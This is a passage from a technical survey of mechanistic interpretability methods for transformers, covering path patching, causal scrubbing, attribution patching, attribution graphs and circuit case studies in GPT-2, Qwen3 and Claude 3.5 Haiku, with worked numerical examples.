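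Avin and colleagues call a variable in this position a recanting witness, after a witness who changes their story. The term covers any variable, other than the starting point, that lies on a selected path and also has an unselected path to the outcome. They prove that if a graph contains a recanting witness, even perfect data from every possible experiment on its variables cannot in general determine the path-specific effect, though linear models are an exception. The corresponding question about painkillers can be answered, because in this graph headaches affect survival only through painkillers.

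The proof uses two populations that look identical in every experiment. In a slightly adapted version, two thirds of people have a symptom without a treatment and one third have it with the treatment. In the first population, one third of people have the symptom only when treated and two thirds have it only when untreated. In the second, one third always have it, one third have it only when untreated, and one third never have it. A trial gives the same frequencies in both, but the share of people who have the symptom only when treated is one third in the first population and zero in the second. If the symptom is a recanting witness, the path-specific effect depends on shares like this one, which a trial cannot measure because it never observes the same person both with and without the treatment.

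Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out that the skip connections in a transformer create a recanting witness for every component. In the small network, f0 is the witness for the path x → f0 → f1 → output, because it also feeds the output directly.

For a network, this does not prevent measurement. A researcher can run the same network on both inputs, store all the activations, and send f0's value for x = 1 to f1 and its value for x = 0 to the output. The computed effect of 4 is exact for this pair of inputs. However, the path still interacts with the others. Its effect is 8 if they are already on, and more data would not make either 4 or 8 the single correct answer. In medicine, the measurement problem and the interaction occur together and are easy to confuse, but the interaction comes from the shape of f1 and would exist even if we knew everything about the system.

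### Path patching and related tests

Path patching measures effects, but researchers usually also want an explanation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) remark in *Causal Abstraction* that in one sense we already know all the low-level causal facts about a network, namely its weights and activations, but we lack a simpler account that people can understand. Their framework specifies when a simple causal model is a faithful simplification of a network. The researcher matches each variable in the model to a part of the network. The simplification is exact if intervening on a variable and intervening on its matching part always lead to corresponding results. It can also be approximate, with a score for how closely the results agree.

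In this framework, activation patching is called interchange intervention. Mediation analysis tests a model with three variables in a chain, input → mediator → output. A hidden vector fits this model if its indirect effect equals the total effect, so the model needs no direct arrow from input to output. In the small network, f0 does not fit because its pure indirect effect is 6, while the total effect is 12.

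Path patching consists of two interchange interventions, the second of which uses the result of the first. To measure the path from f0 through f1, the researcher runs the network on x = 0, sets f0 to 2, its value for x = 1, and records f1's output, which is 4. In a new run on x = 0, the researcher replaces only f1's output, using the recorded 4. The final output is 4, as with Treeify. In a deeper network, the researcher can freeze the components between the sender and the receiver during the first run, so that the change reaches the receiver only along the direct connection.

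To test whether a circuit is enough to produce a behaviour, the researcher cuts every connection outside it, by replacing the values those connections carry, and checks whether the behaviour remains. Geiger and colleagues represent this test with another three-variable model, whose variables are the input, the output and a switch that records whether the connections have been cut. The model has no variable for what the circuit computes, so passing the test shows only that the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour on the inputs tested.

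Causal scrubbing also replaces values inside the proposed circuit. The replacements come from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a head supposedly detects only whether a name occurs twice, its value from any other sentence with a repeated name should work equally well. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe path patching as a simpler special case that involves no claims about which inputs are equivalent. It needs only two inputs for each test, so it takes less compute.

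Patching a path can change a model's answer without showing what information the path carries. Suppose that patching a path between two heads changes the answer in the indirect object task from "Mary" to "John". The path might carry the name itself or its position in the sentence. To find out which, a researcher needs pairs of sentences that differ in only one of these, and a prediction of how the answer should change in each case.

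## Reading paths off weights and gradients

Path patching needs extra runs for every path or set of paths, which is impractical for a model with millions of paths. Several methods instead calculate many contributions at once, from the network's weights or from the gradients of a few runs. They must still handle the nonlinear parts, by holding them fixed, approximating them as linear, or collecting whatever they add in a separate term.

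### Multiplying out an attention-only transformer

Multiplying out the layers of a linear network gives one term per path. Elhage and colleagues did this for small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs, biases or normalisation.

Let x be a matrix with one row for each token's vector. A head h acts on it in two ways. Its attention pattern A(h), a matrix of weights between positions, mixes the rows, and a second matrix V(h), which combines the head's value and output weights, transforms each row. The head then adds A(h)·x·V(h) to the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix U converts the vectors into logits. For two layers, the expansion contains these terms:

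- x·U, the direct path
- A(h)·x·V(h)·U, for each head h in either layer
- A(g)·A(h)·x·V(h)·V(g)·U, for each first-layer head h followed by a second-layer head g

With 12 heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms, which add up exactly to the logits. Two heads in sequence behave like one head with the pattern A(g)·A(h), which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

Researchers can read some behaviour off the weights without running the model. In a one-layer model, a head's attention score depends on the earlier token and the current token, while its effect on the logits depends on the earlier token and the candidate next token. No part of the head depends on all three tokens together, so a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. Elhage and colleagues frequently found errors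 of this kind in their models' weights. Searching the weights is laborious because, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table for a single head has 2.5 billion entries.

The expansion is linear in x only if the attention patterns are held fixed, because they also depend on x. To fix them, we can run the model once, record the patterns, and run it again with those patterns. The terms then give exact contributions for that prompt. If we change the prompt, the patterns change too, and none of the 169 paths accounts for the part of the difference in logits that this causes.

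In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analysed, the interesting interaction took place in the attention patterns. The model contained induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence. If "Sally" followed "Aunt" earlier in the text, an induction head at the next "Aunt" attends to "Sally" and raises its logit. This works because a first-layer head has copied information about each token to the position after it, and the induction head uses this information in its keys. Yet the induction head's contribution appears in the expansion as an ordinary single-head term. The first-layer head is missing from that term because its influence is contained in A(g).

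Elhage and colleagues therefore expanded the attention scores separately. In the second layer, the query and the key are each computed from the sum of a direct contribution and 12 head outputs, so their product, the score, has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. This expansion is also exact, but it does not extend through the softmax, which turns scores into attention weights.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" uses a series of runs to test the importance of virtual heads, which are paths through more than one attention head. Every run keeps the recorded attention patterns fixed. The first run saves each head's output without adding it to the residual stream, so only the direct path remains. The next run adds these saved outputs instead of new ones, which allows paths through one head but not through two. Each further run adds the outputs saved in the run before it, which allows paths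 through one more head. The improvement in the model's predictions from one run to the next measures what paths of that length add. In the two-layer model, paths through two heads added little. The number of runs grows with the length of the paths, not with how many there are, but the test cannot separate paths of equal length.

### Extending the expansion to MLPs

MLPs make up about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and their nonlinear functions cannot be multiplied out into separate terms. In *Unveiling Language Skills via Path-Level Circuit Discovery*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) nevertheless write each layer of GPT-2 small as a sum of 29 terms. These are the incoming vector, the outputs of the 12 heads, the MLP applied to the incoming vector, the MLP applied separately to each of the 12 head outputs, a bias term and two "compensation" terms.

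Chen and colleagues call the head and MLP terms memory circuits, because each multiplies a function of the input by fixed weights, which they regard as the model's memory. The compensation terms contain what the MLP produces only when its inputs arrive together. For two inputs a and b, this is

MLP(a + b) − MLP(a) − MLP(b)

In the small network from earlier sections, the same calculation for f1 gives an interaction of 9 − 4 − 1 = 4. The 29 terms reproduce the layer exactly because the compensation terms are defined as whatever the others leave out. Chen and colleagues describe the decomposition as fully linear, but only the final addition is linear. Each term is a nonlinear function of the layer's input, so multiplying terms across layers would not give the contribution of a path.

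A greedy search finds the important paths by deleting connections. It sets one connection at a time to zero and keeps it at zero if the model's top prediction stays the same. The search is run on texts that require a skill, such as induction, and on altered texts that do not. The skill's paths are those that often survive only in the original texts.

Chen and colleagues removed these paths from the pruned graphs of 500 texts per skill. The model then gave its original answer at most 8% of the time, compared with 18% to 30% after they removed 500 random paths. However, removing one skill's paths did almost as much damage on the texts for every other skill. Chen and colleagues argue that complex skills contain simpler ones, which would explain some of this overlap. The pruned graphs clearly depend on these paths, but the test does not show that the paths are specific to one skill.

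### Path sums from the chain rule

For any differentiable network, the chain rule splits the effect of an infinitesimal change in the input exactly into a sum over paths. The gradient of the output with respect to the input is the sum, over all paths, of the product of the local slopes along each path. For vectors, each local slope is a matrix of derivatives. Backpropagation, the algorithm that calculates gradients during training, computes this sum in one backward pass without listing the paths. It returns only the total, so scoring a single path still requires multiplying the slopes along it.

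For the small network with f0(x) = 2x and f1(z) = z², the products are:

| Path | Product at x = 0 | Product at x = 1 | Average from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x → output | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x → f0 → output | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x → f1 → output | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| x → f0 → f1 → output | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Sum | 3 | 21 | 12 |

Neither gradient gives the actual rise of 12, but the average does. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method, moves the input in a straight line from a baseline to its actual value, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each input's average gradient by the change in that input to get its score. The scores must add up to the change in the output, because integrating a slope recovers the total rise. Averaging each path's product in the same way gives path scores that also add up to this change.

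The averages in the table match those from switching the paths on in every possible order because z² is quadratic. With f1(z) = z³, averaging over orders would give the two paths through f1 credits of 10 and 17, while integrated gradients would give 9 and 18. Both pairs add up to 27, so the requirement that scores add up is no reason to prefer either. Using a straight line is also a convention, and for a language model most points on it are blends of two prompts' token vectors that correspond to no real text. Software approximates the average with a limited number of points, each of which needs its own forward and backward pass.

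### Attribution patching

Activation patching requires a new run for every component. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces these runs with an estimate from a single gradient:

estimated effect = (clean activation − counterfactual activation) · gradient

The dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. The gradient is the slope of the logit difference with respect to the activation, measured in the counterfactual run. One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives the gradients for every component. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching every head at every position of a 100-token prompt would take 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimates that attribution patching is about 30,000 times faster here, counting a backward pass as two forward passes.

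Edge attribution patching uses the same idea for the connection between two components:

estimated effect = (sender's clean output − sender's counterfactual output) · gradient at the receiver's input

The residual stream is a sum, so if we treat the normalisation factor as fixed, the difference in a receiver's input is exactly the sum of the differences in the outputs that feed it. The same three passes therefore score every connection in the network. Each score covers one direct connection and everything that follows the receiver, so it combines many complete paths.

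Both formulas are exact only if everything downstream is linear. In the small network, inserting the clean value of f0 into the counterfactual run raises the output by 6, but the estimate is 2, because the gradient there is 1 and f0 changes by 2. For the connection from f0 to f1, the estimate is 0 because z² is flat at z = 0, but the true effect is 4. If we instead use the gradient from the clean run to estimate the effect of removing f0, we get a drop in output of 14, while the true drop is 10.

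A zero slope causes the most trouble where a function has saturated, or levelled off, so that small changes to its input no longer affect its output. For example, when a head gives almost all its attention to one token, small changes to its scores barely move the attention weights, but a full patch could send its attention elsewhere. Suppose a function rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If a patch lowers the input from 3 to 0, the output falls by 1, but the gradient at 3 predicts no change. Averaging the gradient along the line from 3 to 0 gives ⅓, and multiplying that by the input change of −3 gives the correct output change of −1. This is slower than using a single gradient because every extra point needs more passes.

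Nanda compared the estimates with real activation patching on the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were decent for small components, such as one head's output, but poor for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Nanda recommends using the method to narrow down a search, then actually patching the highest-scoring components. This rules out components that only look important, but it doesn't recover those whose effect the gradient missed, which is the error that saturation causes.

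### Attribution graphs

A path between two MLP layers is hard to interpret even if its score is exact, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) address both this problem and the nonlinearity of MLPs by training a second network, a transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. The transcoder uses many features, only a few of which are active on any token. Many of these features respond to something recognisable, such as the word "digital" or a sum that ends in 5.

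In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Its activation is zero if its input is below a threshold and equal to its input otherwise. This activation is multiplied by a fixed output vector for each layer the feature contributes to. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. When it fully replaced the MLPs, the model's top prediction stayed the same on about half of a set of moderately difficult prompts.

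That is too inaccurate for studying the original model, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt. They add the difference between the real MLP outputs and the transcoder's, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their recorded values. The corrected version's activations and logits match the original's exactly on that prompt. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) earlier built a strictly linear graph for GPT-2 small in a similar way.

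The attribution graph has nodes for the tokens, the active features, the corrections (error nodes) and the possible outputs. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

A(s → t) = activation of s × w(s → t)

Here w(s → t) sums every route from s to t through attention heads and skip connections, excluding routes through other features. This is the same expansion as for the attention-only transformer, applied between two features. A feature's incoming edges sum exactly to its input before the threshold, apart from any fixed bias. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so any path traced back to an error node ends there without an explanation.

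To rank nodes, Ameisen and colleagues drop the signs of the edges and scale each node's incoming edges to sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, then

influence = A + A² + A³ + ... = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

which is the formula for total effects in path analysis. The scaled version measures a share of influence and no longer a change in the output. For example, a feature that receives +5 from one node and −4 from another has a net input of only 1, but the two nodes get 56% and 44% of the influence. By default, the researchers then remove nodes with little influence, which leaves about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

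The graph for "36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, shows separate paths for the last digit of the sum and for its approximate size. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. The last-digit path shut down, the size path stayed mostly intact, and the model answered 98 instead of 95. In a broader test of the 18-layer model on 20 prompts, they set features to zero one at a time and compared the changes in later features with the influence scores. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two orderings were identical.

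These interventions are not fully independent of the graph because they also keep the attention patterns frozen. A direct edge is therefore almost certain to pass, and Ameisen and colleagues point out that only the indirect effects are a real test. In the case studies, they often had to push features to negative values to change the answer, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. When they disturbed the corrected model and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The results drifted apart over further layers, so long paths through a graph need more checking than short ones.

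The cross-layer design shortens paths, which makes graphs easier to read but can misrepresent the model. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduced this chain to features in the first layer. It also hid a stage at which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, which may be part of how the original model works.

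Later research has mostly tried to reduce the role of error nodes. The usual measure is the replacement score, the share of influence from the tokens to the output that avoids error nodes. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) lets the layers share one budget of active features, and on 100 prompts it scored 0.04 higher than a per-layer version with the same budget. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) questions whether transcoders are necessary. With 10 to 100 active units, one published set of transcoders scored higher than graphs made from the model's own neurons, but another type of transcoder did not. Ameisen and colleagues had earlier found that transcoders clearly outperformed neurons. A high score does not prove that a graph shows the right mechanism, because a transcoder can reproduce an MLP's outputs by a different calculation.

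### Explaining the attention patterns

Attribution graphs freeze attention patterns, so, like the two-layer expansion, they don't explain how those patterns form. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that the direct effects in such a graph are exact but omit any influence on attention patterns. For a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Ameisen and colleagues' graph traces the answer "Sally" to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to that word.

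Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill part of this gap by expanding the attention scores in terms of features. If the vectors at the two positions are sums of features, the score is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a(i) × a(j) × m(i, j) + terms for biases and errors

Here a(i) is the activation of a feature at the current position, a(j) is the activation of a feature at the earlier position, and m(i, j) depends on the head's weights. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the important heads appeared to attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When the researchers suppressed the aunt-or-uncle feature on "Sally" only in those heads' score calculations, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts.

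Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of all heads to get this result. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, fewer than half as many were enough. They suspect that later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending. If so, freezing attention during a test would make a path look more essential than it is.

A researcher also needs to know which heads carry a given edge. The number of possible routes through heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features, so Kamath and colleagues rewrite the residual stream as features at every layer. Each edge then spans only one layer, so there are no chains of heads across layers to trace, and the contributions of the heads within that layer add up. However, edges through MLPs now depend on gradients and are no longer exact.

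Knowing which attention heads carried information can reveal a difference that the features alone do not. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both cases, information from "banana" reached the features that determined the answer, and the source features did not explain why the answers differed. However, one group of heads attended to "banana" and carried the information when the colour matched, and a different group did so when it did not. Replacing a yellow feature with a red one in the inputs to these heads' attention scores changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

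Other researchers replace the attention layers as well as the MLPs. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which imitates an attention layer using many more heads than the original. Each head writes in a single direction, and few heads are active on any token. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for the model Qwen3-1.7B that combine Lorsa heads with transcoder features and list the feature pairs that contribute to each head's attention.

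*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trains the model further so that most attention connections have no effect. The sparse model needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90% of the attribution. The simpler paths belong to the retrained model, and the original may work differently.

The softmax still complicates the feature-pair method, because a position's attention weight depends on its own score and on the scores of all its competitors. A head may therefore attend to "Sally" partly because something lowered another name's score. Kamath and colleagues can calculate these negative contributions but still have to find the important ones by hand.

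## Path patching experiments on trained transformers

Scores calculated from weights and gradients need checking against patching experiments on the model. Researchers first patched single components of language models, and began patching paths in 2022.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, brought mediation analysis to language models. They gave GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and divided the probability of "he" by the probability of "she". For this prompt the probabilities were 3.1% and 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raised the ratio to 13.1. They defined the total effect as the proportional change in this ratio, which here was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 93.

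To find the neurons responsible, they left "nurse" in the prompt but set selected neurons at that word to their activations for "man". The resulting change in the ratio is the neurons' pure indirect effect. Across 17 sentence templates and 169 professions, switching 4% of the neurons in GPT-2 small was enough to match the effect of switching all of them. More than half of these neurons were in the token vectors or the first layer.

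To study attention heads, Vig and colleagues used prompts such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" implies that "she" is the nurse, and "was screaming" implies the farmer. They changed "she" to "he" and patched the heads' attention weights. Patching ten of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small had the same effect as patching all of them, and the first six heads their search selected were all in layers 4 and 5. The effect was not concentrated in this way in an untrained copy of the network.

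The neurons' separate effects added up to 4.0 in GPT-2 small, while switching all of them together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues concluded that neurons amplify one another. However, much of this gap could come from measuring effects as ratios. If ten components each double the ratio, each has an effect of 1 alone, so the separate effects add up to 10. Together they multiply the ratio by 1,024, for an effect of 1,023, even though each component adds the same amount to the logit difference regardless of the others. With the attention prompts, where the total effect in GPT-2 small was only 0.25, the heads' separate effects added up to nearly their joint effect.

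Like all activation patching, this design identifies components but not routes, and Vig and colleagues suggested path-specific effects as a next step.

### The four runs of path patching

Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate these routes in the indirect object task. The researcher chooses a sender, which is one attention head, and one or more receivers. A receiver can be the query, key or value input of a later head, or the final state of the residual stream, from which the model computes the logits. The original sentence is of the "Mary and John" type. The replacement sentence has the same wording but three unrelated names, so no name repeats and there is no single right answer. The procedure takes four forward passes:

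1. Run the model on the replacement sentence and save every head's output.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save every head's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, but give the sender its output from the first run and hold every other head at its output from the second. Let the MLPs and normalisation steps recompute. Record the values that the receivers would now have.
4. Run it on the original sentence once more, insert the recorded values at the receivers, let everything after them recompute, and measure the logit difference.

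Wang and colleagues averaged the result over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop in the logit difference means the connection from sender to receiver matters for the task.

They called this the sender's direct effect on the receiver, but it includes routes through MLPs, because the third run blocks only routes through other attention heads. A head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small (counting layers from 0, as these papers do) has three MLPs between it and the logits, in layers 9, 10 and 11. A path can enter or skip each one, so the head's "direct effect on the logits" combines eight routes. A head that influenced the answer only through an MLP would still appear to act directly.

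### How GPT-2 small finds the indirect object

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, first patching the path from each head to the logits. They found three heads that pushed the output strongly towards the right name and two that pushed it away. The first three attend to "Mary" from the last word of the prompt and copy the name into the output. In a separate test on names in general, the copied name had one of the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

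The next step was to find what directs these heads to "Mary" when "John" is also in the sentence. Patching the paths into their queries identified four earlier heads, which Wang and colleagues named S-inhibition heads because they reduce attention to the subject. Patching the paths into those heads' values and keys, and then into the keys of the heads found there, completed the circuit of 26 heads:

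| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Record, at the word after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use this record at the second "John" to signal that the name is repeated and where |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the last word and steer attention away from "John" |
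| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are disabled |

Three of the induction and duplicate-token heads fit their descriptions only loosely, because they also attend to other words. The purpose of the negative name movers is uncertain, though Wang and colleagues speculated that they limit the model's losses when it is wrong.

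To find out whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the name "John" or its position, Wang and colleagues patched these heads' outputs from sentences in which only one of the two had changed. The normal logit difference was 3.55. Replacing the name with a random one while keeping the position reduced it to 2.45, and reversing the position while keeping the name reduced it to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". A simple sum fitted all six combinations fairly well:

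logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each variable is 1 for the original signal and −1 for the reversed signal, and the name variable is 0 if the name is random. The position therefore matters more than twice as much as the name.

The circuit leaves out the MLPs, which Wang and colleagues never patched and always left running. Disabling any one MLP except the first did little harm, but disabling all the later ones together made the model unable to do the task. The 26-head circuit therefore describes how information moves between words, while the MLPs make an unexplained contribution at most steps.

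### Tracing "greater than" back from the output

In the next well-known case, the MLPs performed the central computation. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is a number above 32. They measured the total probability of valid end years minus that of invalid ones, which was 81.7% for the unaltered model.

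For the replacement prompts, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that promotes years after the start year will then promote years after 1701, including many that are too early for the original prompt. They treated each MLP as a separate node and patched the path from each head and MLP to the logits. MLPs 8 to 11 and head 9.1 (head 1 in layer 9) had the largest effects.

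An MLP works on one position at a time, so the MLPs at the end of the prompt cannot read the start year themselves. To find where they get it, Hanna and colleagues patched paths into each MLP in turn, starting with the last. MLP 10 feeds both the logits and MLP 11, so for each possible sender they patched two paths together:

- sender → MLP 10 → logits
- sender → MLP 10 → MLP 11 → logits

They continued back to MLP 8 and ended with a circuit of four MLPs and seven heads. The heads attend to the last two digits of the start year and bring them to the end of the prompt. MLPs 9 and 10 raise the logits of later years, and MLP 11 mostly raises those within about 50 years, which limits the length of the war the model predicts. MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs. Patching its direct path to the logits reduced performance by 14%, while patching its paths through later MLPs reduced it by 39%.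 For MLP 10 the figures were 56% and 16%. Wang and colleagues' definition of a direct effect would have hidden most of this structure, because it would have counted a head that passes the year to an MLP as acting directly on the logits.

To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave the original prompt only to the paths inside it and the 01 prompt to everything else. The score was 72.7%, about 89% of the original score. Swapping the two prompts gave −36.6%, so the rest of the network could not do the task by itself. They were less successful at explaining how the MLPs compare numbers. No single neuron in MLP 10 made the comparison, but the ten most important neurons together roughly produced the right pattern.

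### Plural pronouns in a newer model

In *A Circuit for Plural Reference*, Dang, Nouwen and Poesio (2026) applied path patching to Qwen3-1.7B, an Alibaba model with about 15 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small. Their prompts include "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", which the model can complete with "them". The replacement prompt has "bike" instead of "sister", which makes "her" a more likely completion.

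Path patching whole attention layers showed that only layer 23 affected the output directly. Two of its heads, 23.12 and 23.13, had the strongest effects and attended to both "Mary" and "sister". Patching their keys and values at "sister" sharply reduced the probability of "them". Patching their queries made no difference, whereas the name movers in GPT-2 small are controlled through their queries. Further patching traced the values to heads in layers 15, 17, 19 and 21, especially head 17.9. This head attends to the whole phrase "Mary and her sister" but only to part of "Mary and her bike".

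Dang and colleagues found comparable heads in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium. They infer what each head does largely from where it attends, and they did not test whether these heads are enough to produce the behaviour. They also describe their method inconsistently, saying in one place that they restore the components after the patched one to their original values, and in another that they restore the components before it. Only the first version isolates a direct effect, because a patch does not change earlier components.

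The model is small by 2026 standards and barely larger than GPT-2 XL, which researchers were already path patching in 2023. Researchers have instead used attribution graphs for tracing in much larger models, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### Testing the standard account of induction

The studies so far used path patching to discover a circuit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues turned it into a test for a circuit that someone has already proposed. The hypothesis is a list of important paths. The unimportant ones receive a counterfactual input, and the researchers measure how far the output changes:

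average unexplained effect = average distance between the original output and the output after switching the unimportant paths

Dividing by the average total effect, the distance when every path is switched, gives a score:

proportion explained = 1 − average unexplained effect / average total effect

One hypothesis about the small network from earlier sections is that f1 does not use the output of f0. Switching the path from f0 to f1 changes the output from 12 to 4, so the hypothesis leaves an effect of 8 unexplained. The total effect, from switching all the paths, is 12, so the hypothesis explains 1 − 8/12, or 33%, of the effect on this pair of inputs. The score can be negative, because switching some of the paths can change the output more than switching all of them.

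The measure averages the size of each error, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. Wang and colleagues' measure of faithfulness compares the circuit's average logit difference with the model's, so a circuit whose logit difference was 1 too high on half the sentences and 1 too low on the rest would appear perfectly faithful.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the test to Elhage and colleagues' account of induction heads, which had become standard. Under this account, the induction head in the "Aunt Sally" example gets its query from the current "Aunt", its key from the first-layer head that copied "Aunt" forward, and its value from "Sally" itself. Elhage and colleagues had warned that more complex versions were possible.

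The test used a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs, run on 100,000 passages of ordinary web text. The distance was the absolute change in the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the actual next token. All paths that avoided the two induction heads always kept the original input, so a score of 0% means that a hypothesis does no better than assuming these two heads are irrelevant. The score rose as the researchers added paths:

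| Hypothesis | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 28.2% |
| Plus each token's information about itself, by way of first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Plus a few earlier tokens as context | 55.2% |
| Plus paths by which head 1.5 recognises tokens that are likely to repeat | 73.5% |

The first addition covered first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position. These heads write a transformed copy of the current token there, which the induction heads can read along with the token itself. The second addition let the induction heads match several words at once, so that a repeated phrase gives a stronger signal than a repeated word. Three tokens of context were enough, and longer windows added little.

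For the last addition, the researchers looked at individual words on which the patched model did worse than the original. Many were names that had already appeared, such as "Newport", even where no sequence was repeating. They concluded that head 1.5 also predicts, more crudely, that words which often repeat will do so again. This requires information about the earlier word itself to reach the head's key, through paths that the standard account had left out.

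The test covered everything the two heads did on ordinary text, including work unrelated to induction, so the low first score does not mean that the standard account of induction is wrong. The test does show that the account describes a minor part of what these heads contribute, and that even their induction uses more information than the account includes. Adding paths was expected to raise the score somewhat, because a hypothesis that includes every path scores 100% by definition. The informative result is that a modest number of well-chosen paths raised it by 45 percentage points but still missed more than a quarter of the effect.

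### What to put in place of the original value

All of these figures depend on the values substituted into the switched paths. Wang and colleagues first tried setting the output of disabled heads to zero, but the results were noisy, perhaps because later components rely on a head's usual output. When they tested the whole circuit, they therefore replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average. They took the average over sentences with three different names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information that a name is repeated. An average over ordinary sentences from the task would have kept that information, because all of them repeat a name.

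Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues compared noise with a matched replacement in GPT-2 small. They used the prompt "The organization estimates that" followed by a number and a hyphen. The model usually completes the range with a larger number, and it produces a number of some kind 88.1% of the time. Adding random noise to the input of head 5.6 reduced this rate to 82.5%, and adding it to the input of head 6.1 reduced the rate to 83.9%. When they replaced the number in the prompt with a different number, patching either head left the rate at about 88%.

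Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest that these two heads help the model recognise that it has just read a number. Noise destroys that information, whereas replacing one number with another preserves it. If so, both results are correct. The noise experiment finds heads that detect whether there is a number at all, while the replacement experiment finds heads that depend on which number it is. Noise also implicated more heads overall, possibly because it disturbs the network in unnatural ways, but Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that nobody can settle this without knowing the true mechanism.

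The replacement results have some independent support. When Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept only the paths through two of the 144 heads, 9.1 and 8.8, and the paths that pass through no heads, the hypothesis scored 72.8%. Both heads are also in the "greater than" circuit that Hanna and colleagues found with different prompts and a different replacement.

### Values that no input produces

A patched network may also behave in ways that the normal network never does. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied this for patches that replace only part of a component's activation, along a chosen direction. Their simplest example has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x:

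output = 0 × first unit + 2 × second unit + 1 × third unit

The output always equals x and comes entirely through the third unit. The first unit varies with x but has no influence on the output, and the second could influence the output but is zero for every x. Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the values for x = 5, but only along the direction that combines the first two units equally. The average of those two units rises from 0.5 to 2.5, so the patch adds 2 to each. The hidden values become 3, 2 and 1, and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for x = 5, even though the patch did not change the only unit that normally carries the information.

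Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. It appeared to encode the position of the names, but it lay in an MLP layer that contributes almost nothing to the circuit. They found it by searching for directions whose patches change the answer, and such a search can easily find directions that do so by accident. Swapping a component's whole activation avoids this particular problem. In the example it would give 5, 0 and 5, values that an input really produces.

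Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argued in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the result reflects how networks represent information and is not an illusion. They also criticised Makelov and colleagues' test for illusions. The test repeats the patch using only the part of the direction that the output weights can read, and the direction is suspect if the effect shrinks a great deal. Applied to the third unit, which carries everything, the test reduces the patched output from 5 to 1.8, so it would reject the correct answer too. Wu and colleagues added that the patches in GPT-2's MLP layers produced the predicted name at most 4.2% of the time, which they considered a failure to find anything.

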